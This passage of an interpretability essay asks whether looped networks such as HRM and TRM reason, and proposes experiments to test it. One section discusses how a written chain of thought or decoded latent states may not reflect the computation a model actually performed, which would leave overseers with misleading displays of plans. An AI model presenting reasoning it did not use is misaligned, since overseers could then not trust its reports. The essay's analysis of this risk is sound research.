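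In one of their tasks, a network receives four items and must determine whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. One possible algorithm checks each pair in turn, then compares the two results. To test whether the network does this, a researcher runs it on one input and replaces the part of its hidden state that supposedly records "the first pair matches" with the same part from a run on another input. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer after the swap should be the one the algorithm predicts. The score under this standard is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

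The difficulty is in "the part that supposedly records". A network may spread a fact over many units, so the method first recodes the whole hidden state with a reversible mapping, makes the swap, and then undoes the recoding. Sutter and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any network, some mapping gives a perfect score if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
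- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because a hidden state that preserves the whole input contains enough information to calculate anything the algorithm would. A complicated enough mapping can do that calculation itself, then map the result to a state that makes the network give the predicted answer.

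Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In the matching task, the network had three layers and the most powerful mapping in the main comparison had ten. Simple linear mappings found the algorithm's variables much better in the early layers than in the third, which seems to show where in the network the computation happens. But the ten-layer mapping scored almost perfectly in every layer. A mapping of this kind even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

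A second test used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The two smallest never learned to do this. The mapping still aligned an algorithm for the task with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights.

These experiments don't show that every algorithm is easy to find in every network. Accuracy for one of the three algorithms for the matching task stayed near 50%, the score for guessing, apparently because the mapping was not powerful enough. A mapping trained on sentences with some names also failed on sentences with others, so testing on new cases can expose at least some mappings that fit their training examples without finding a procedure that applies more widely.

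Allowing only linear mappings avoids the triviality, but it assumes that networks store facts linearly, which may be false. Those who say that HRM's reasons exist in a distributed code that simple probes miss may be right, but they need to say how complicated a decoder they would accept, because if they allowed any decoder, they could find the same reasons in an untrained network.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

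Even a more restricted mapping may not give a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ.

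The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check all its possible explanations. They found 85 smaller networks inside it, called circuits, that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had perfect matches by the swapping test, 159 altogether.

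Some of these explanations differ only in which units they pick out, which wouldn't matter much to someone asking whether a network reasons. But others attribute different intermediate steps to the same network, and the usual tests can't distinguish between them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right either. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one match of the second kind, and none had exactly one interpretation of the first kind. The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, which had only five units per hidden layer.

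Training one network to compute more logical functions, up to about four, reduced the number of possible explanations. This suggests that networks with more to compute can be interpreted in fewer ways. HRM and TRM are far larger than these networks, and Sudoku is far harder than XOR, so the numbers may not carry over. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so many explanations can still exist at a somewhat larger scale.

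A network's behavior may not need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the same motions in different terms, and physicists use both without having to decide which is true. Similarly, several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. The claim that a network reasons is more demanding, because it is about which steps the network actually takes.

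### Decoding larger models

The looped language model Huginn shows how much the text decoded from a state can depend on the decoder. Huginn has four blocks that it applies repeatedly and two more that turn the result into a word. Lu and colleagues decoded its states in two ways, either by sending them straight to the output layer or by running the last two blocks first. On arithmetic questions, a state from the fourth looped block decoded directly into words such as "unity" and "friendships". When they ran the last two blocks first, the same state gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For the first looped block, direct decoding gave mostly numbers, while running the last two blocks first gave words such as "answer". Wang and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they included an extra pass in their pictures of HRM.

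Lu and colleagues then checked whether Huginn calculates steps in the right order. To calculate 2 × 3 + 1, a person would get 6 first and then 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, they tracked how highly it ranked the intermediate and final results after each loop. Both rose quickly in the early loops, and the final result did not lag behind the intermediate one. Around the sixth loop, the two swapped places in most examples, which could mean that Huginn was revising the answer.

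Looping didn't replace written steps either. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and loops beyond 32 didn't help. With written steps, accuracy was 24.9% under strict marking. Lu and colleagues don't rule out latent reasoning too subtle for their methods to detect.

Another design, Coconut, replaces written steps with latent steps, or "continuous thoughts", which are arrays of numbers that the language model feeds back to itself. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether these latent steps affect the answer. They trained four models to use either written steps or five latent steps, gave them multiple-choice exam questions, and then swapped the steps between questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

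| Model | Written steps | Written steps, swapped | Latent steps | Latent steps, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping written steps did great damage, while swapping latent ones did almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are placeholders and that the models work out the answers elsewhere. That is convincing for these exam questions, but many of them need knowledge more than a chain of steps, and the models had learned to use latent steps on logic problems. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the original Coconut experiments with a smaller model, it solved 96.3% of one set of logic problems with latent steps and 77.7% with written steps. They didn't report a swapping test on those problems,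 where the latent steps might have mattered more.

HRM's slow state passes the swapping test on Sudoku, so it is no placeholder.

### Written steps can mislead too

A chain of thought is easier to read than an array of numbers, but it may not accurately record how the model got its answer. Wang and Reid (2026) raise this concern in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, citing Lanham and colleagues (2023). Zhang and colleagues make the same point, citing evidence from Turpin and colleagues (2023).

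The swapping results show that the written text influenced the answers, but not that the text was a good argument or that the model used it as a reader would. A model could copy an answer's letter from someone else's steps without following any of them. Written and latent steps therefore differ in degree. With written steps, the reader at least sees the same words that the model reads back in, without having to choose a decoder.

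People who oversee AI systems therefore shouldn't treat a readable display of latent states as a substitute for a written chain of thought, let alone for tests of what the system does. A developer could unintentionally mislead them by showing a convincing series of intermediate plans that the system never used. Before relying on such a display to catch a dangerous plan, they should know whether changing the displayed plan changes what the system does, and whether the decoder still works in situations unlike those used to build it.

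### When is a state a step of thought?

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain pattern in TRM's latent state means "this cell can't contain a 4". The researcher should fix the mapping from patterns to facts before examining the runs it is supposed to explain, and should limit the mapping's complexity. Otherwise, the reasoning that the researcher attributes to TRM may come from the mapping instead.

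The claim should also predict what happens when someone inserts the pattern. If TRM was about to write a 4 in that cell, it should write another digit there and place the 4 elsewhere in the row. A random change of the same size should not have this effect, and the same method should fail on an untrained network. The probe findings on HRM failed a random-change control.

Finally, the mapping should work on puzzles that were not used to build it, preferably including some with different arrangements of clues. The mapping that failed on unfamiliar names suggests that an accidental match is unlikely to keep predicting the right changes on new puzzles.

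## Which tests would tell the two views apart?

Most of the evidence about HRM and TRM comes from scores on the kinds of puzzle they trained on, which both views can explain. A network can solve new Sudokus either by inferring each digit from other digits or by moving between nearly legal grids until one fits. A better test changes something that should affect one of these processes but not the other.

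### What a score leaves open

Comparisons with large language models are especially hard to interpret. Pencil Puzzle Bench is a collection of 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 types. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM on six of the types and reported results for five. With 100 noisy runs per puzzle, TRM solved 91.2% of the test puzzles. The best of seven language models solved 34.7% from a single prompt, and 55.1% were solved by at least one of the seven using some method. But TRM had trained on these types of puzzle, and Sghaier and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies that built the language models knows whether those models had too. The seven included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which now have successors. TRM can't attempt the other 88 types without more training.

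In a fairer comparison from the same study, a one-pass Transformer with 27 million parameters, trained on the same puzzles as TRM, solved 2.0%, while TRM solved 62.6% without any noise. This is good evidence that looping helps, but it doesn't show what the loop does.

Marking a maze correct only when the path matches the answer key can also make a network look worse than it is, so sceptics and defenders could quote different scores from the same test. Krishna and colleagues tested a TRM on 1,000 mazes. Its path matched the key on 78.8% of them, was as short as the key's on 86.3%, and was valid on 97.9%.

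On ARC-AGI-1, a network can match TRM's score without looping over a latent state. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small Transformer scored 44% after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The score is self-reported and applies to the public tasks. The network does take sequential steps, but each step outputs one symbol of the answer grid, using the earlier symbols as input.

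The 2025 claim that tiny networks beat large ones on ARC-AGI is also out of date. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's language model verified scores, as of July 2026, of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The best small recursive network that Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested scored 59.5% and 11.7%, though on the public tasks, which differ from those used for the verified scores. This removes an argument for small networks, but if a low score in 2025 didn't show that language models can't reason, scoring below them in 2026 doesn't show that TRM can't.

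### Arithmetic with larger numbers

Shakhvalieva and colleagues used two problems whose test cases differ from the training cases in a known way. They retrained HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model in a single codebase, along with an eight-layer Transformer that answers in one pass and their own 13.6-million-parameter recursive network.

Their arithmetic puzzles use reverse Polish notation, in which an operator follows the numbers it combines. The network sees the numbers and the final value and has to supply the operators:

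```
3 4 ? 5 ?  =  35        answer:  +  ×        (3 + 4) × 5 = 35
```

An expression has three to eight numbers from 1 to 9, so the longest have 4⁷ = 16,384 possible answers. All the test expressions use combinations of numbers that never occurred in training. Some have final values between 0 and 101, the range used in training, and others between 102 and 201. Arithmetic works the same way at 150 as at 50, so a network that had learned to calculate and search should lose little accuracy on the larger values.

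The other problem is Conway's Game of Life. The network receives a starting grid of up to 17×17 cells and a number k, and must output the grid after k generations. The out-of-distribution tests either use new starting grids or require 1, 2, 3 or 10 more generations than the network was trained on for that grid.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with two attempts per input on ARC-AGI.

| Test | One-pass Transformer | HRM | TRM | Universal Reasoning Model | Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network |
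|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, familiar range | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, larger values | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life, familiar | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Game of Life, out of distribution | 7.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 | 65.8 |
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
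| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

HRM and TRM seem to have mastered the arithmetic puzzles when the values are in the range they were trained on. On larger values, TRM loses almost two thirds of its accuracy and HRM loses more, as a sceptic would expect if the networks had learned patterns specific to the training range. Still, TRM solves nearly five times as many of these harder puzzles as the one-pass network, so some of what it learned carries over.

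The Game of Life result is worse for TRM. TRM does no better than the network without a loop, even on familiar cases, although repeating one rule k times seems ideal for a looped network. TRM's loop could repeat a rule, but training didn't teach it to use the loop that way here.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own network barely loses accuracy on the out-of-distribution Game of Life tests, but I doubt that it simulates the generations one by one. In one training run that they examined closely, accuracy peaked at the third, fourth or fifth outer step on every test, then stayed flat or drifted slightly down through step 24. Ten extra generations took no extra outer steps. The test is also less demanding than it sounds, because the limit on k, the number of generations, applied separately to each starting grid, so the network's training may have included longer runs from other grids. Sorting the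 answers by k would show whether long runs are harder for it.

There are two reasons for caution about the older benchmarks in the table. TRM's scores on Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1, and HRM's on ARC-AGI-1, match those in Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2025 paper to the decimal, which is surprising for retrained networks. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also trained on the full Sudoku training set instead of the usual 1,000 puzzles. Neither problem affects the arithmetic and Game of Life figures.

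### The same loop with different training

For the gradient-path experiment, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained the network eight times with the same data, architecture and random seed. The network always ran four cycles per outer step, and each cycle had two fast updates and one slow update. The runs differed in how many of the last cycles the gradient passed through, and in how many fast updates it passed through within each of those cycles. Each entry in the table gives final accuracy on familiar values, then on larger ones.

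| Fast updates per cycle in the gradient | Last cycle | Last 2 cycles | Last 3 cycles | All 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 / 13.9 | 99.5 / 7.9 | 99.6 / 8.8 | 99.3 / 65.5 |
| 2 | 98.1 / 23.7 | 96.3 / 71.2 | 95.9 / 47.5 | 89.1 / 59.9 |

With two cycles and two fast updates in the gradient, the network reached 71.16% on larger values. With three cycles and one fast update, it reached 17.88% at its best checkpoint and finished at 8.80%. Both networks run the same loop, and the gradient passed through six updates in both, so neither the recursion nor the length of the gradient path explains the gap. It is therefore no safer to claim that looped networks in general guess than to claim that they reason.

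The table also suggests why HRM and TRM did badly. HRM's gradient covers one fast update in the last cycle, and with that setting the new network scored 13.9% on larger values, almost the same as HRM's 13.8%. TRM's gradient covers the whole last cycle, and with that setting the new network scored 23.7%, below TRM's 36.2%. The new network's lead over HRM and TRM on this test seems to come mostly from the gradient path, so they might also generalise better if trained differently.

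Accuracy jumps from 8.8% to 65.5% between two neighbouring entries, so with one run per setting, chance may account for part of the pattern. The researchers also chose the best setting by its score on the larger values, so 71.2% somewhat overstates its accuracy. Even so, a high score on familiar values can hide failure on larger ones. With two cycles and one fast update, accuracy on larger values peaked at 20.9% a fifth of the way through training and fell to 7.9% by the end, while accuracy on familiar values finished at 99.5%.

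Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tried to train one network on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together. It reached 28.2% on arithmetic and less than 0.1% on the Game of Life. It solved no Sudokus or mazes, though it got 87.5% of the maze symbols right. They stopped the run after 300 of 2,000 planned passes through the data and don't claim that joint training is impossible. Sghaier and colleagues had more success training a TRM on several types of pencil puzzle, which are more alike than those four tasks.

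### What each view predicts

To be tested, both views have to be specific enough to be wrong. The defender could claim that the updates are inferences, which use facts about the puzzle as its rules require, so the procedure should work wherever the rules apply. If the network only moves between familiar-looking grids until one fits, as the sceptic could claim, its success should depend on how closely a puzzle resembles the training puzzles. The table lists seven tests and the criterion each one bears on. A test marked "None known" may still have been run.

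| Test | Criterion | If the updates are inferences | If the network seeks a familiar-looking grid | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps than in training | Transfer | Accuracy holds, given enough updates | Accuracy falls sharply | Mixed: earlier looped networks solved much larger mazes, and TRM with an added layer tracked longer lists of shuffles, but HRM fell to 0.3% on the Game of Life |
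| Nearly solved puzzles | Transfer | These are the easiest | Failures where training had few such grids | HRM often failed until its training included easier puzzles; none known for TRM |
| Relabelled but equivalent puzzles | Transfer | The same answer under every labelling | The answer varies with the labels | It varies for HRM on Sudoku and for TRM on ARC-AGI |
| Changed rules | Transfer | A trained network learns the new rules much faster than a fresh one | Little head start | None known for Sudoku; earlier training helped TRM learn new ARC-AGI tasks |
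| A new task given only by examples | Transfer | Solvable without training on the task | Not solvable | HRM and TRM can't attempt it as built |
| Steps used against difficulty | Effort scaling | Longer chains of deduction take more steps | Steps depend mainly on the starting state | Mixed |
| Damage to the state, then recovery | Error correction | The network returns to its own puzzle's solution | It stays wherever the damage put it | HRM rebuilds a deleted draft but keeps one from another puzzle; TRM tolerates small disturbances, but no test with a replaced draft is known |

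The rows on nearly solved and relabelled puzzles support the sceptic's view. But HRM stopped failing on nearly solved Sudokus after more varied training, so those failures may be due more to the training set than to a limit on what such a network can learn.

Diagonal Sudoku would be a good choice for the test of changed rules. It adds the rule that both long diagonals must also contain each digit once. TRM's input doesn't include the rules, so the network can't adjust to the change without further training. A fair test would train two TRMs on a hundred diagonal puzzles, one already trained on ordinary Sudokus and one starting from random weights. If the first has learned something like "a digit can appear only once in a group of cells", it should have a head start, because it needs to learn only two new groups. A third network, trained first on mazes, would show how much of any head start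 comes from earlier training of any kind.

HRM and TRM depend on puzzle identifiers, so they would need a redesign to take a new task given only by examples. ARC Prize lists as an open question how identifiers compare with examples supplied in the input. Until someone publishes a version that takes examples, the test in this row can't count against either view of the latent updates.

Results on effort depend on how researchers measure difficulty. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, the attention version of TRM finished the 100 easier Sudokus sooner than the hard ones, and solved 21 of the easier ones in the first outer step. But among the hard puzzles it solved within 512 steps, those that made a conventional solver guess more often took very slightly fewer steps. The rank correlation was −0.097, and −0.105 for the version without attention. Counting guesses measures difficulty for a program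 that works by trial and error, so it may be the wrong scale for a network that doesn't. The number of rounds of simple deduction is a better scale for testing whether the updates are inferences, provided the puzzles have equal numbers of blanks.

The recovery tests on TRM also need larger disturbances. When Krishna and colleagues measured how a disturbance grows or shrinks, they changed the state by one ten-thousandth of its size. A network that recovers from such a small change is stable, but stability is a weaker property than error correction. Putting another puzzle's draft into TRM would be more informative, as it was with HRM.

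### Three benchmarks as tests

Sudoku-Bench (Seely and colleagues, 2025) has suitable puzzles for the test of changed rules because it focuses on Sudoku variants, which add rules to the standard game. Krishna and colleagues took their 100 easier puzzles from this collection, but those are ordinary Sudokus. The variants' rules usually come in words, which TRM can't read, so researchers would have to encode the rules as extra symbols in the grid or retrain the network for each variant.

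Pencil Puzzle Bench could provide the same test without any text. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM on puzzle types that included nurikabe and tapa. In both, the solver must shade a connected region that contains no 2×2 block, but the number clues work differently. Training on one and then measuring how quickly the network learns the other would show whether it had learned the shared rules separately from the clues. The benchmark can also check a language model's answer move by move. Applying that check to TRM's successive drafts could show whether it goes wrong at a particular step or only ever changes many cells at once. If the network is simply trained and tested on the same puzzle types, the benchmark has the same weakness as Sudoku-Extreme.

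ARC-AGI-3 tests transfer to new tasks most directly. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them. HRM and TRM can't be tested on these games because they only turn one grid into another. They can't choose an action, observe the result and update a hypothesis about the rules. A small recursive network could be one component of a player, but the score would then also depend on the rest of the system.

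ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September 2026 when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting and 99.9% at its best. This comparison resembles a test of whether later performance depends on earlier reasoning, but the second setup also condenses long conversations, which may have affected the scores. ARC Prize can also examine language models' recorded reasoning, whereas HRM and TRM leave no such record. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote a strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy.

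### Planting a digit

None of the seven tests checks whether a fact inside the network has the consequences that the rules require. A Sudoku with two solutions would make this possible. Here is a small one:

```
  puzzle         solution 1       solution 2

. . | 3 4        1 2 | 3 4        2 1 | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2        3 4 | 1 2        3 4 | 1 2
----+----        ----+----        ----+----
. . | 4 3        2 1 | 4 3        1 2 | 4 3
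4 3 | 2 1        4 3 | 2 1        4 3 | 2 1
```

Suppose a network has settled on solution 1, and an experimenter alters its latent state so that the top left cell holds a 2. The row now requires a 1 in the cell to the right, and the column requires a 1 in the blank below. The remaining blank shares no row, column or block with the planted 2, so it has to become a 2 only because those two cells have become 1s. All other cells should stay the same.

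The full experiment would use 9×9 puzzles and at least five separately trained TRMs, since single runs vary so much. All the training puzzles would have one solution and need at most, say, six rounds of simple deduction. The experimenter would first build a pattern for each digit in each cell by averaging the cell's latent state over thousands of unrelated puzzles in which that cell holds that digit. The experimenter would then let TRM settle on one solution of a new puzzle with two solutions, insert into one cell the pattern for the digit it has in the other solution, and hold that pattern there while the network continues. The patterns need to be averages because one copied from a run that had reached the other solution might contain that whole solution.

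If the updates are inferences, the grid should change to the other solution, and cells that are the same in both solutions should keep their digits. A network that only searches for a legal grid might also reach the other solution eventually, since it is the only legal grid left. But it would probably change many unrelated cells on the way, and its solving time would probably vary between puzzles for reasons unrelated to the chain of deductions. It might also leave the planted digit in conflict with its neighbours.

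Freezing the intermediate cells tests whether the last blank depends on them. In the small puzzle, the experimenter can keep both neighbouring cells as they were in solution 1. If the last blank still changes to a 2, the network isn't reaching that answer through the steps of the proof.

The random change and the untrained network described earlier would serve as controls here too. The experiment also needs three others:

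- A digit that neither solution allows there should leave a conflict, and the halting signal should stay low.
- TRM should find the other solution when it receives the digit as an ordinary clue. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the puzzle is too hard for it.
- The method should succeed on a looped network whose weights someone has set by hand to carry out simple deductions.

The searches inside HRM so far have not included the last control. Without it, we can't tell whether a search failed because there were no inferences or because the method couldn't detect them.

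Parts of this are known to work. Kniazev and Fijalkow changed a Transformer's choices by inserting Sudoku facts into its state, and TRM found several completions of the same N-Queens board although it had trained only on boards with one completion. Computing time is not much of an obstacle either, since Krishna and colleagues ran 1,000 puzzles for 512 outer steps, including all their measurements, in about an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

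The final part of the experiment would use planted digits whose consequences take twelve rounds of deduction to work out, twice as many as any training puzzle needed. If TRM still changes the whole chain correctly, the defender has evidence of dependence, causal content and transfer in the same network. If TRM works out none of the consequences while the hand-built network passes, the sceptic has the first good evidence that the inferences are absent rather than hidden. I think the most likely result is that TRM changes the cells next to the planted digit correctly but gets the distant ones wrong, because these networks generalise so unevenly. That would mean TRM has learned to apply some of the rules of Sudoku locally but can't apply them through a long chain of deductions.
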